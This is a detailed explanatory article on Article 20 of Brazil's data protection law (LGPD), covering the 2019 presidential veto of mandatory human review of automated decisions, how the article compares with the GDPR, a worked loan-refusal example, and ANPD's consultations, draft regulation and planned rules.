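# Brazil's right to review of automated decisions (LGPD Article 20) and the choice of ANPD to coordinate AI regulation

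## What Article 20 gives a person

Article 20 of Brazil's General Personal Data Protection Law (LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018) lets people ask for review of decisions that software has made about them using their personal data. It can cover a bank's refusal of credit, a recruitment platform's rejection of a CV or a welfare agency's denial of a benefit, provided no human took part in the decision. ANPD, the national data protection regulator, enforces the article. Its enforcement record is now part of the debate over whether it should also coordinate AI regulation under a bill that the Senate passed in December 2024.

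The right to review belongs to the data subject, the natural person whom the data concern, so a company cannot invoke it, according to the consolidated text of the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018) published by the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house. The request goes to the controller, the public or private person or body that decides how and why to process the data. A foreign controller has the same duties as a Brazilian one if it processes the data in Brazil, collected them there, or uses them to serve people there. The LGPD does not apply to purely private uses, to journalism and art, or to processing exclusively for public security, national defence or criminal investigation, so it mostly does not cover police algorithms. However, Brazil's Supreme Court has extended parts of the law to criminal investigations, according to *Opinion 28/2025* (2025), an assessment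 of Brazilian law by the EDPB, the European Union's board of data protection authorities.

Congress created ANPD in 2019 as the National Data Protection Authority and made it independent in 2022. A September 2025 measure turned it into the National Data Protection Agency. ANPD interprets the LGPD, issues binding regulations and imposes penalties. Since opening a new online platform in July 2024, it has received around 400 complaints and 100 requests a month about data rights of every kind. Those figures come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which allows personal data to flow from the EU to Brazil without further authorisation.

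### The text in force

The opening sentence of Article 20 gives a data subject the right to request review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and that affect their interests. It expressly includes decisions meant to define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality, but other decisions can also qualify. Naming profiles still matters because a profile is often an intermediate product, such as a score that somebody else will use later.

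The first numbered paragraph requires the controller to provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision whenever a person asks. The controller may still protect its commercial and industrial secrets. The wording does not make this duty depend on a request for review, so a person can ask for the explanation first and then decide whether to contest the decision.

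If the controller withholds information on grounds of commercial or industrial secrecy, the second paragraph allows ANPD to audit the processing for discriminatory aspects. The audit is optional and covers only discrimination, so a model whose income estimates are equally inaccurate for everyone would pass. A third paragraph would have required a human reviewer, but the president vetoed it in 2019.

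The European Commission reads the secrecy exception narrowly. In its view, secrecy is not a blanket ground for refusal, and controllers should find ways to disclose information while protecting their business interests. It also concludes from ANPD's audit power that a controller cannot cite secrecy to avoid dealing with a request. The paragraph that grants this power gives that conclusion weak support, because ANPD may choose not to audit and the applicant is not entitled to see an audit's findings. The EDPB was more cautious when it reviewed the draft decision, and asked the Commission to monitor how the secrecy limits affect individuals and ANPD's own access to information in practice.

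### "Solely", "interests" and "review"

The word "solely" excludes decisions in which a human plays a real part, but the boundary is hard to draw. Bentes, Bioni and colleagues (2023), in *Para além da proteção de dados*, contrast two loans. In the first, a customer applies through online banking, and software sets the interest rate and decides whether to lend. In the second, an algorithm calculates a credit score and sends it to the account manager, who decides. The first is plainly within Article 20. In the second, they suggest that the customer could demand review of the automated part if it affects her interests, and of the manager's part too if the manager contributed nothing significant.

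Almada and Maranhão (2023), in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, reach a similar result from Article 20's list of profiles. They accept that the article doesn't cover a decision that a human makes at the end of the process. But they argue that calculating a credit score is itself a decision that defines a credit profile, so a person can have the score reviewed even when a human grants or refuses the loan. Without a reading like this, a lender could avoid the article by having an employee confirm each automated decision.

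Specialists disagree about what counts as a decision. Almada and Maranhão exclude recommender systems, such as those that select news on social networks, from the definition. But Data Privacy Brasil (2026), a research and teaching organisation, treats the ranking of social media content as an automated decision that a user might want reviewed.

"Affect their interests" is a low threshold, since the person need not show a legal effect or a serious loss. Almada and Maranhão think any legally recognised interest can support a request, at least until courts or regulations narrow the phrase. They doubt that ANPD could narrow it by exempting trivial decisions, because a regulation cannot exclude cases that the statute covers. ANPD could instead set a simpler procedure for those decisions.

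Review differs from the LGPD's separate right to correct inaccurate data. If a lender has recorded the wrong income, correction is enough. But Almada and Maranhão point out that many automated decisions are actions, which are not true or false in the way a recorded income is. A CV filter may reject a candidate using accurate data. She disputes whether it should have rejected her, and correcting data would do little to help. Review, on their account, covers the whole process that led to the outcome and makes reversal possible. It does not guarantee reversal, because a reviewer, even a human one, may reach the same conclusion.

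### What the article leaves open

Article 20 does not specify who must carry out the review or set a deadline for it. The LGPD's 15-day limit applies to requests for confirmation and access, and its rule that a controller must act at once or give reasons for delay applies to the rights in Article 18. Bentes and colleagues argue that the purpose of the law calls for an immediate answer, or one within a reasonable time, under Article 20 as well. This interpretation is sensible, but a slow controller can dispute it. For public bodies, separate statutes on administrative procedure and access to information set the deadlines.

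Article 20 also sets no standard of review. It does not say whether the controller must check the data, the model or the fairness of the result, or whether it must hear the applicant, give reasons or suspend the decision in the meantime. Under the text alone, a lender could run the same data through the same model again, get the same refusal and count that as a review. This would fail the test that Almada and Maranhão propose, because nobody would have examined the process, but their test is an academic proposal and does not bind lenders. Freire, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Implicações do uso de inteligência artificial à proteção de dados pessoais*, conclude that the lack of clear definitions may keep the rights to explanation and review from working in practice.

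A person must know that software made a decision before she can think to ask for a review, and Data Privacy Brasil observes that this is often not evident when a digital bank refuses credit or a job platform turns someone down. Article 20 does not require controllers to tell people that a decision was automated. The LGPD's general transparency rules might, but ANPD (2025) recorded disagreement over whether the law expressly requires controllers to tell people that they use AI. The disagreement arose in a call for input on AI that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew 124 participants.

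### The difference from the GDPR

Brazilian legislators drew heavily on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Brazil's rules on automated decisions resemble the GDPR's Article 22, but less closely than the European Commission suggests when it describes them as similar.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Bentes and colleagues summarise three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

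Almada and Maranhão regard Article 20 of the LGPD and Article 22 of the GDPR as opposite models. European courts and authorities tend to treat Article 22 as a prohibition on automated decisions, though some European scholars read it as a right to be invoked afterwards, much like the Brazilian one. Article 20 presupposes that controllers may make automated decisions, since a right to request review would otherwise make no sense. Almada and Maranhão regard this implicit permission as a right of the controller, which is stronger than the absence of a ban. A European bank must therefore fit its automated lending into one of the exceptions to the prohibition before it starts, while a Brazilian bank needs only one of the LGPD's ordinary legal grounds for processing data, which include "protection of credit", and its customers can request review after they are refused.

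The Brazilian right is broader in scope than Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions whose effects are too slight for Article 22, and it applies whatever legal ground the controller relies on. The LGPD also expressly requires controllers to explain their criteria and procedures, whereas European scholars still disagree about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. More people can therefore request a review in Brazil, although the law guarantees them less than the GDPR does. Almada and Maranhão warn that a company that copies its European compliance procedure would impose prior controls that Brazilian law does not require and would have difficulty handling the larger volume of reviews that it permits.

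The European Commission had a reason not to pursue this difference. It was assessing protection for data sent from the EU, and it noted that a controller making decisions about people whose data was sent would typically be subject to the GDPR directly. Someone applying for a loan in Recife can rely only on the Brazilian law.

### A refused loan

Suppose Ana applies for a loan in a bank's app. A credit model calculates a score from her income, debts and payment history, and the app refuses the loan because her score is below the bank's cut-off. No employee sees the application. Article 20 applies because the decision is solely automated and affects her interest in obtaining credit.

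She writes to the bank and asks for a review and an explanation. She can also request access to her data, which is useful because this request, unlike the other two, has a deadline. Within 15 days the bank must give her a full statement that includes the origin of the data and the criteria used, again subject to trade secrets. If the statement contains a debt she has already paid, she can demand correction.

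If the bank consulted a credit-history database, Ana also has a right to review of exclusively automated decisions under Brazil's law on these databases, known as the Cadastro Positivo (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 12.414, de 9 de junho de 2011*, 2011). This right predates the LGPD. She requests the review from whoever consulted the database, in this case the bank. She may also learn the main elements and criteria of the risk analysis within ten days, except for business secrets. The ten-day limit does not apply to the review, and the law, like Article 20, does not specify a human reviewer. The older law goes further than Article 20 in two respects. Companies on the register can use it, and it bars certain information from credit scores, including health, sex, ethnic origin, political and religious convictions, and the fact that a person has looked up her own record.

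The bank now has to explain its decision. Saying that the application "did not meet our internal policy" would hardly count as clear and adequate information about criteria. To answer fairly, the bank would name the kinds of data the model used, describe how they affect the score, and tell Ana that her score fell below the cut-off. It could plausibly withhold the source code and the exact weight of each variable. It is less certain whether the bank must identify the factor that led to the refusal, and it may not know. Almada and Maranhão note that this factor can be hard to establish when there are hundreds of variables, although techniques for explaining models can help.

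The bank then assigns the review to a second model. That model could still detect that the first one used the paid-off debt, recalculate the score with corrected data, and check that the software applied the bank's own cut-off. With data on many applicants, it could also test whether refusals fall more heavily on one group than another. But it would not normally assess whether the bank's criteria were reasonable for someone in Ana's position. If her income dipped for three months because she was ill, and neither model has a variable for illness, the second will also miss the reason. If the bank trained both models on the same lending records, they are likely to make the same errors. Idec, Brazil's consumer defence institute, made this objection more bluntly to a congressional committee in *Tratamento de dados no setor privado*, saying that the algorithms that made the mistake would be reviewing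 it.

Almada and Maranhão judged in 2023 that review without a human was workable only for particularly simple tasks. They argued partly that computers handle ambiguous legal language and context badly, but language models have since become far better at both. Their other worry applies however capable the reviewing system is. Ana cannot tell whether the second model assessed her case afresh or merely validated the first result, and the bank can cite trade secrets for both models.

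If the refusal stands, she can petition ANPD or a consumer protection body, or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action. In a damages claim, the judge may shift the burden of proof to the bank. The bank must not hold the request against her when she next applies. The European Commission notes that if ANPD finds the bank violated her rights, ANPD's own penalty rules prevent it from classing the infringement as light.

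## Should the review be done by a human? The 2019 veto

Congress twice passed a requirement for human review, in 2018 and in 2019. A presidential decree removed the first requirement. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the second, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

### How the wording changed

The LGPD of August 2018 gave data subjects a right to request review "by a natural person" of solely automated decisions. The *Tabela Comparativa* by the law firm Machado Meyer, which sets the successive texts side by side, shows that Provisional Measure 869 of 28 December 2018 dropped the phrase "by a natural person". A provisional measure is a presidential decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress passes it into statute. President Michel Temer issued this one mainly to create ANPD, because he had vetoed the chapter of the 2018 law that set up a data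 protection authority.

The government did not explain the change to Article 20 when it proposed the measure. The planning minister sent Temer the draft with a memorandum, Colnago Junior's *EM nº 00239/2018 MP* (2018), whose seven paragraphs are all about the new authority. Deputy Orlando Silva, rapporteur of a joint committee of Congress, pointed out in Congresso Nacional's *Parecer (CN) nº 1, de 2019* (2019) that under the new wording a computer could also carry out the review.

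When Congress converted the measure into a bill, it restored the requirement that a natural person do the review, but moved it to a new third paragraph and made it subject to an ANPD regulation. That regulation had to take into account "the nature and size of the entity or the volume of data processing operations". Both houses passed the committee's text unanimously, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*.

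Putting the requirement in its own paragraph made it easier to remove, because Brazil's constitution lets a president veto a whole paragraph but not individual words. The 2018 phrase was part of the article's opening sentence, so it could not have been vetoed separately. On 8 July 2019 Bolsonaro vetoed the third paragraph, which contained the requirement, and signed most of the rest as Law 13.853. The LGPD's main provisions were not due to take effect until 2020, so no Brazilian company had yet had to provide a human reviewer under Article 20, and both sides of the dispute were relying on predictions.

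### One senator short

Overriding a veto takes the votes of at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, according to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a news report by Serpro, the state data-processing company. These are majorities of each house's full membership, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to keep the veto.

The two houses voted in joint session on 2 October 2019. The session record of the Senado Federal gives these results:

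| House | To override | To keep the veto | Needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Deputies | 261 | 163 | 257 |
| Senate | 40 | 15 | 41 |

The Chamber cleared the threshold for overturning the veto by four votes, but the Senate missed it by one, so the veto stood. Of the senators who cast a vote, 73% voted to overturn it.

Attendance strongly affected the outcome. Davi Alcolumbre, who presided, counted 70 senators as present, but only 55 voted. Many had gone back to their offices while the deputies debated, and he spent part of the vote calling senators to the chamber by name. Meanwhile, opinion was moving against the veto. Eduardo Braga, the leader of the MDB, first told his party's senators to keep it, then reversed himself, saying that citizens needed a physical person responsible for their complaint. Rodrigo Pacheco of the Democratas also withdrew his instruction to keep the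 veto and left his senators free to choose. Rodrigo Cunha of the PSDB asked for more time for colleagues to arrive. Alcolumbre promised ten minutes and later closed the vote.

Eight days earlier, Congress had considered the other eight vetoes to the same law and rejected five of them, Serpro reports. Those votes restored ANPD's power to suspend a database or prohibit a company from processing data, along with the rules for using that power. Bolsonaro had warned that such sanctions could harm the stability of the financial system, and his objection to human review was also largely about finance.

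### The case for the veto

Bolsonaro gave his reasons in the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019). He argued that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make the current business plans of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable, and would affect how financial institutions analysed credit risk and developed new business models. He expected this to reduce the supply of consumer credit through changes in the quality of guarantees and the volume and price of lending, with further effects on inflation and the conduct of monetary policy. The ministries of economy and science, the comptroller general's office (CGU) and the central bank had all recommended the veto.

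On the floor, the deputy whom Alcolumbre called to defend the veto waived his turn, and Vinicius Poit, of the pro-market party Novo, made the case instead while announcing how his party would vote. He described someone who starts a business with a friend, writes a program and ends up serving 100,000 people, and asked how they could review every little error by hand. He added that humans cannot review some algorithms at all, and that no human can check everything a computer does. Joice Hasselmann, speaking for the government, said that the cost of hiring reviewers would keep start-ups out of Brazil. The deputy known as JHC accepted that large companies could cope but thought that 90% of the market could not.

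In his example, Poit confuses the number of decisions with the number of reviews. Under the vetoed paragraph, a human would have reviewed a decision only when the data subject asked. Suppose a lender refuses 40,000 applications a month and each review takes half an hour. If 1% of those applicants request a review, the work takes 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. If 20% do, it takes 4,000 hours, or about 25 jobs. The burden could be trivial or serious depending on how many people ask, and neither Bolsonaro's message nor the speeches against human review included an estimate.

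His point about algorithms that humans cannot review is harder to dismiss. A reviewer doesn't have to repeat the calculation to check the data, hear the applicant or reverse a result that makes no sense. But a reviewer who cannot tell why the model refused an application may simply defer to it, which is a reason to doubt the quality of human review more than its feasibility. A model that is this hard to understand also creates a problem for the company, because the veto did not remove the company's duty to explain its criteria.

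The argument about credit holds only if reviews cost enough, or reverse enough sound refusals, to change what lenders charge or how much they lend, and if that change is large enough to affect inflation. The vetoed paragraph did not oblige a bank to reverse a refusal, and the bank would have used its own reviewer. Correcting mistaken refusals would increase lending. The GDPR already places a similar duty on many European lenders, which suggests that a credit market can function with one, though it does not show what the duty costs.

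### The case for a human reviewer

Orlando Silva, who had written the committee's report, led the argument for overriding the veto. He told Congress that people make algorithms, so algorithms contain mistakes that can damage people's lives, and that US courts had already seen many such cases. He also tried to reassure businesses by saying that ANPD would settle the details of the review and that small companies and start-ups would be treated differently.

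Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 30 civil society organisations, had written to party leaders before the vote. It was concerned about companies profiling people by consumption, leisure habits or place of residence to decide who gets credit or a job. Congresso em Foco set out the case that such systems can go wrong through faulty data analysis or their own design, and that review by another machine would be useless to the citizen. The consumer group Idec likewise told legislators in *O Legislativo precisa defender os consumidores!* that human review was necessary to prevent discrimination and errors introduced by automated models. Idec belongs to the coalition and was summarising its position, so this is not a separate argument.

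These objections support a right to review, but they support requiring a human reviewer less strongly. Discrimination is usually visible only across many cases, and an employee reviewing one refused loan does not see the others. Human reviewers also have their own prejudices. A person is more useful in a case like Ana's, where the models had no variable for her illness.

Two other deputies defended the paragraph by playing down its scope. Celso Russomanno said that it covered only mistyped data, which a start-up's owner could fix without hiring anyone. Aguinaldo Ribeiro described it as a human looking into the misuse of someone's data. This may have helped in the Senate, since Pacheco mentioned talking to both before he released his party's senators. But Russomanno was describing the LGPD's separate right to correction, so under his reading the paragraph would have added little to the law,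 though it would also have cost companies little.

His argument about responsibility was better. He said a person should make corrections because nobody can hold a computer civilly or criminally liable for them. The company remains liable whoever conducts the review, but if a named employee does it, the applicant has someone to question and the company has someone who must account for the answer.

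### Did the vetoed paragraph already answer the cost objection?

Bolsonaro objected to requiring human review of "each and every" solely automated decision. But the paragraph he vetoed required ANPD to consider a company's nature and size, or its volume of processing, when regulating that requirement. Silva's supporters could therefore argue that Congress had not written the rigid rule the president objected to.

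The strength of this reply depends on what ANPD could have done with the power. On a generous reading, it could have exempted small companies from human review. On a stricter reading, a natural person always had to do the review, and ANPD could only vary the procedure, for example by allowing a small lender more time. The stricter reading fits the words better, because the paragraph stated the duty first and left ANPD to regulate how companies would meet it. Almada and Maranhão's view that a regulation cannot exclude cases the statute covers also supports the stricter reading.

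Even so, the paragraph partly addressed the worry about start-ups, as did another provision of the law that Bolsonaro signed the same day. Article 55-J, as published in Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), lets ANPD write simplified rules, with different deadlines, for small companies and for businesses that declare themselves start-ups. With both provisions in force, ANPD could have made the duty fairly light for Poit's two friends. But the paragraph's criteria did not settle their case, because a company with two employees and 100,000 customers is small by size and large by volume.

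The paragraph offered banks much less. A large bank could not claim small size or low volume, so ANPD would have had little reason to exempt it, and the objection about credit still applied. The paragraph also varied the duty according to the company, when it would have been more sensible to vary it according to the kind of decision. A tiny recruitment start-up can deprive someone of a job as surely as a large one can. The paragraph also drew no distinction between a bank's refusal of a mortgage and its choice of which customers to offer a discount, so "each and every decision" was a fair description on this point.

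The paragraph therefore addressed only part of the cost objection, because companies would not have known what the duty would cost until ANPD wrote its regulation. In October 2019 deputies still spoke of ANPD as a future body, so an investor could reasonably have doubted Silva's assurances. Still, that uncertainty hardly justified deleting the duty rather than delaying it until the regulation existed.

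### The opinions behind the veto

The ministries and the central bank may have had better evidence than the message contained. A member of the public used Brazil's Access to Information Law to request the complete file, including the technical and legal opinions. The presidency withheld the legal opinions, citing lawyers' professional secrecy, and told the requester to ask each ministry and the central bank for their own notes. It released other papers, including the 2018 memorandum. Onyx Lorenzoni, the president's chief of staff, rejected a second appeal.

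The next appeal went to CGU, which oversees access to information. Although CGU had itself recommended the veto, it sided with the requester. The government's lawyers can need secrecy when they may later have to defend a veto in a constitutional case, but CGU reasoned that this veto rested on the public interest, so there was no such case to protect. It therefore granted access, according to a later ruling by the government's final appeal body for information requests, the Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações (*Decisão CMRI nº 498/2025/CMRI/CC/PR*, 2025). That ruling does not record whether the presidency handed over the opinions.

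A requester would probably lose the same appeal today. CGU's *Parecer 15/2020* (2020) concluded that legal opinions behind a veto should stay closed even after the president publishes the veto, unless the responsible official agrees to release them. In the 2025 case, the Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações applied that approach to the file on another law and also refused access to the technical documents.

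### When a human reviewer helps

Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *"Falhas de IA" e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, distinguish two kinds of failure, which is a more useful basis than company size for deciding who needs human review. Miriam Wimmer was a director of ANPD when she co-wrote the paper. A system may be inaccurate because of poor data, bad programming or a meaningless correlation. Or it may be making a decision that depends on compassion, context or contested values, where a low error rate does not settle whether a machine should decide.

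Human reviewers are better than programs at correcting inaccurate decisions only in some cases. Wimmer and Doneda describe a Scottish football club whose automated cameras kept following an official's bald head instead of the ball, a mistake anyone watching would have spotted immediately. An error in a credit model with hundreds of variables is much less obvious, and another program may well find it before a person does. Wimmer and Doneda also acknowledge a school of thought, including Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, that expects algorithms to be more accurate than people because they avoid human cognitive biases. If that is true of a particular model, reviewers who often overrule it will make its decisions worse on average.

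The argument from values does not depend on accuracy, so it still applies if AI becomes more accurate. Wimmer and Doneda mention lethal force, prison sentences and the allocation of hospital beds. Consumer credit is a weaker example, because a lender can legitimately care mostly about repayment. The government's main argument in the Brazilian dispute concerned credit, and for an ordinary loan the case for human review depends on whether it catches mistakes.

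They would make human involvement depend on the nature of the decision and its consequences for the person, including effects on fundamental rights, the risk of discrimination and whether the harm is reversible. A lighter form of involvement may be enough if the system is transparent and auditable, its decisions are explainable and little is at stake. Under this approach, even a small clinic would need to involve a person in a decision that irreversibly deprived someone of medical treatment, while a discount offer would not require this even at a large bank.

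A review by a human can also be a formality. Wimmer and Doneda cite guidance from the EU data protection authorities' former working group, under which a company cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by adding a symbolic human step. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The working group wrote this test to determine whether a decision is solely automated, but it suits reviews equally well.

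In Ana's case, an employee who sees only her score and cannot approve anyone below the cut-off will only delay the second refusal. An employee who can read her medical certificate and approve the loan may correct what both models missed. The vetoed paragraph required review by a natural person but did not specify what authority or competence that person needed. Unless ANPD had added those conditions, a bank could have complied by having a clerk confirm the computer's answer.

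### What the article requires after the veto

The most common reading is that a machine may do the review. Serpro reported this as the consequence of the vote that same evening, and Silva's committee had read the provisional measure's identical wording the same way. The drafting history strongly supports this reading, since the law once contained the words "by a natural person" and no longer does. But this doesn't mean that any rerun of the software counts as a review. The veto removed the requirement of a human reviewer but kept the word "review", and most of the legislators who voted that night wanted to restore the requirement, so the episode is poor evidence that Congress meant to accept an empty procedure.

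Other laws can still require human review. The federal administrative procedure law of 1999 sends appeals to an "authority", which it defines as a public servant or agent with power to decide. A person denied a benefit by a federal agency's software can therefore generally reach a human through an ordinary administrative appeal. A Brazilian company that makes automated decisions about people in the EU may have to offer human intervention under the GDPR. Anyone can also sue and have a judge consider the decision, but few people will do that over a small loan. These routes leave a gap for private decisions within Brazil, including most of the credit and recruitment decisions that worried the coalition.

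ANPD might still require human review by regulation. Article 55-J allows it to issue rules on data protection and to give the final administrative interpretation of the LGPD, and the veto removed a duty without adding a prohibition. Even JHC, who feared that a general duty would harm start-ups, told Congress that ANPD's directors would define how human review should work and for which companies.

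A company could reply that a regulator may not restore by rule what the president removed from the statute. It could also cite the LGPD's requirement that ANPD intervene as little as possible when it places burdens on private companies. ANPD would have to hold a public consultation and analyse the rule's impact before issuing it. A rule that required a human for every review would be easy to challenge, because it would recreate the vetoed paragraph without its flexibility. ANPD could more easily defend a rule that defined what a genuine review must achieve and required a person only for serious decisions in which a machine could not meet that standard. It had an opportunity to do this in a draft resolution on data subjects' rights, which covered Article 20 and which its lawyers assessed in *Parecer nº 00056/2025* (2025).

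## What ANPD and the courts have done with Article 20

ANPD has worked on Article 20 through two projects, one on AI and one on data subjects' rights. By 30 June 2026, neither had produced a binding rule or a finished guide. The rights project has a draft regulation that would set deadlines for reviews. The AI project is supposed to clarify how the article applies to AI systems, but ANPD was still writing the text. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for questions of federal statute, has applied the article in the case of a driver whom a ride-hailing company removed from its app.

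### The AI project

ANPD opened the AI project in May 2024, according to *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026*, a progress report by ANPD staff (Machado and Vieira, 2026). In the opening document, ANPD acknowledged that the law requires it to regulate Article 20, but suggested that guides and technical studies might deal with the subject better. A bank, for example, would have to obey a regulation, whereas a guide would only explain how ANPD interprets the law.

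The project's call for input opened on 6 November 2024 with 15 questions, three of them specifically about Article 20. It was due to close on 5 December, but ANPD's *Despacho 0157773* (2024) extended it to 24 January 2025. Of the 124 participants, 99 replied through the government's consultation platform and 25 by email. Nine replies came from abroad, and 61% of the Brazilian participants were in the Southeast, the country's richest region.

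Half of the 124 participants were individuals, a quarter were private companies, 22% non-profit organisations and 3% public institutions. But 70 participants said they were answering for an organisation that processes personal data, so some of the individuals were too. The replies are therefore a poor guide to what the public thinks.

In April 2025 ANPD staff published a technical note that sorted the replies into points of agreement and disagreement. They discarded repeated contributions and did not count how many participants took each side, so the note can't show which view had the most support. It is useful for the arguments it collects, but it does not commit ANPD to any of them.

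### What counts as a solely automated decision

Participants broadly agreed that a decision falls outside Article 20 only if a human plays a meaningful part in it. An employee who merely endorses the software's result does not play such a part.

Contributors disagreed about intermediate decisions, such as a credit score that a manager later uses. Two contributors wanted Article 20 to cover those that influence later decisions, and wanted the controller to be responsible for identifying them. Others replied that an intermediate decision has no effect on anyone. That is hard to accept for credit scores, since a low score can decide an application before the manager looks at it.

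Participants also disagreed about generative AI. Some argued that a language model does not make decisions because it only predicts the next word or phrase. But however a model produces its text, a company can use that text to make decisions automatically. For example, a recruiter's software could use a model to rank applicants and then reject the bottom half without human involvement.

Brasscom, a trade association for Brazil's technology companies, argued for a narrow reading. It would exclude a decision if somebody weighs and interprets the software's output before applying it, and it would exclude mere inferences, recommendations and generated content altogether. It also proposed criteria for deciding when a decision affects someone's interests:

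- it prevents the person from exercising legal rights for a prolonged period, which compromises fundamental rights;
- it harms access to essential services such as education, health or transport;
- it is unlawful and has serious effects, as in cases of discrimination.

Ana's refused loan might meet none of these criteria, so if ANPD adopted Brasscom's list as a test, it would exclude cases that the statute covers.

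### Human review in the replies

The participants generally accepted that a person should review decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and they widely recommended human review as good practice. But some argued that the law does not require human review and that automated review can be enough if it works. They repeated the objection about cost from the veto debate and added that human reviewers tend to trust the machine.

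At the other extreme, one contributor wanted a human to review and approve every automated decision that affects a person's life, however slightly. This would cost companies far more than the vetoed paragraph would have, because they would have to review even decisions that nobody had contested.

A more workable suggestion was for ANPD to treat a company's policy of human review as a mitigating circumstance when enforcing the law. This could encourage human review without restoring the vetoed duty, but the incentive would be weak for a company that did not expect ANPD to investigate it.

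Brasscom said that the LGPD does not provide for human review and that Brazil had not adopted the European right to it. Yet when answering about customer service channels, it said human supervision or review was essential to making them effective, especially in exceptional or less common cases. These answers are compatible because good service can require more than the law does. But in the second answer, Brasscom concedes much of the practical case for a human reviewer in situations like Ana's.

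Brasscom also listed processes that it thought should be exempt from any right to human review, including spam filters, spelling correction and fraud prevention. The first two exemptions are easy to accept, but the third is harder because a false alarm can lock a customer out of an account, and the customer may need a person to fix the problem.

### Explanations and trade secrets

Participants agreed that explanations should be in plain language and help people contest decisions. Many thought a person needed to understand the rule behind a decision but not necessarily the technical details. Some wanted full disclosure, but others thought controllers need only disclose which data they had collected and why. The second standard looks too low, since Article 20 requires controllers to explain their criteria and procedures.

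Brasscom accepted that an explanation must let a person request a review and judge whether the decision was discriminatory. But it would let controllers withhold their methodologies, confidential business data and strategic information. A "methodology" could include most of what the law calls a procedure. Ana's bank might tell her that it considered her income and debts, then refuse to say how they counted against her on the grounds that this was its methodology.

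Some participants suggested audits to check whether a company's claim of secrecy is true. This would go further than the audit in Article 20, which is meant to detect discrimination. Finding out whether a model discriminates doesn't establish whether the company has a genuine secret to protect.

Several contributors asked ANPD to hold back on AI requirements until Congress had dealt with Bill 2338, the proposed general AI law. ANPD continued the project, but slowly. Machado and Vieira report that on 30 June 2026, some 17 months after the call for input closed, staff were still drafting the text. They had not yet held an internal consultation on it or completed an impact analysis.

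### The draft regulation on data subjects' rights

The rights project began earlier, under ANPD's 2021–2022 agenda, and is further along. It covers Article 20 along with access, correction, deletion and other rights. The federal attorney general's office summarised the impact analysis and the draft regulation in a September 2025 legal opinion (AGU, 2025).

The impact analysis compared doing nothing, publishing guides and issuing a regulation. ANPD's staff chose a regulation because they expected inaction to prolong legal uncertainty and lead to more lawsuits, and they thought few companies would follow voluntary guides. Their doubt about voluntary guides is also a good argument against relying on guidance in the AI project, at least for deadlines and other duties that cost companies money.

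If the draft applied to Ana's loan, the bank would have 15 days to answer her request for an explanation. The answer would have to describe how the system works, the data and criteria it used, the risks, and the stages of the decision. Before the review, the bank would have to offer her an explanation and give her five days to comment on any correction of her data. It would have 30 days to answer the review request, and the review could not leave her worse off. The bank could refuse the review if it proved that a human had played a substantial part in the decision.

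The draft also addresses some gaps in the statute. Privacy notices would have to cover automated decisions, which would help people discover that they have something to contest, although many people never read these notices. A controller would have to give written reasons for refusing a request and could not rely on a generic claim of commercial secrecy. Associations more than a year old could represent their members. ANPD could penalise controllers that missed a deadline.

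The draft limits the right to review to decisions that "significantly" affect a person's interests or rights, a qualification that Article 20 does not contain. This would spare companies from reviewing trivial decisions, such as which discount to show a customer. But a data subject could challenge the qualification if Almada and Maranhão are right about the limits of ANPD's powers. AGU found no obvious illegality in the draft.

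AGU objected to the rule that a review must not leave people worse off, because the draft gives no criteria for judging what is worse. Suppose a bank offers someone 10,000 reais at a high interest rate and, after a review, offers 6,000 at a lower one. Whether the second offer is worse depends on what the borrower needs. AGU also pointed out that the draft refers to "proven" trade secrets without saying how a company would prove one.

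AGU's summary mentions no requirement for a human reviewer. When ANPD consulted its staff on the draft in May and June 2025, one commenter pointed out that the board had already decided not to require human customer service in its rules on data protection officers, the people who handle privacy matters for an organisation. Customer service is not the same as review, but the decision suggests the board is reluctant to require companies to provide a person. Under the draft as AGU describes it, Ana's bank could probably still have a second model do her review, provided the bank met the deadlines and did not worsen the result.

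By 30 June 2026 ANPD had published the impact analysis, and the draft was with Lorena Coutinho, the director responsible for presenting it to the board. The regulatory staff had completed the further technical analysis she requested. The board still had to decide whether to open a public consultation. The LGPD requires one before ANPD can issue the regulation, so the text may change considerably.

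### What ANPD plans for 2027 and 2028

ANPD's *Agenda Regulatória*, a draft plan for 2027–2028, keeps the rights project and gives the review of automated decisions an item of its own. It has no general AI item of the kind in the current agenda. The dates most relevant to Article 20 are as follows:

| Subject | Impact analysis | Consultation | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subjects' rights | Already published | No date given | First half of 2027 |
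| Generative AI and data protection | Second half of 2027 | First half of 2028 | Second half of 2028 |
| Use of data for credit protection | Second half of 2027 | First half of 2028 | Second half of 2028 |
| Review of automated decisions | First half of 2028 | Second half of 2028 | No date given |

Under the new item on automated decisions, ANPD is to write procedures that respect due process, set criteria for whether and when to require human intervention, and define what controllers must disclose. The item therefore takes up the question the veto left open. But the plan ends with a consultation in late 2028, so a final rule would probably not arrive before 2029, ten years after the veto.

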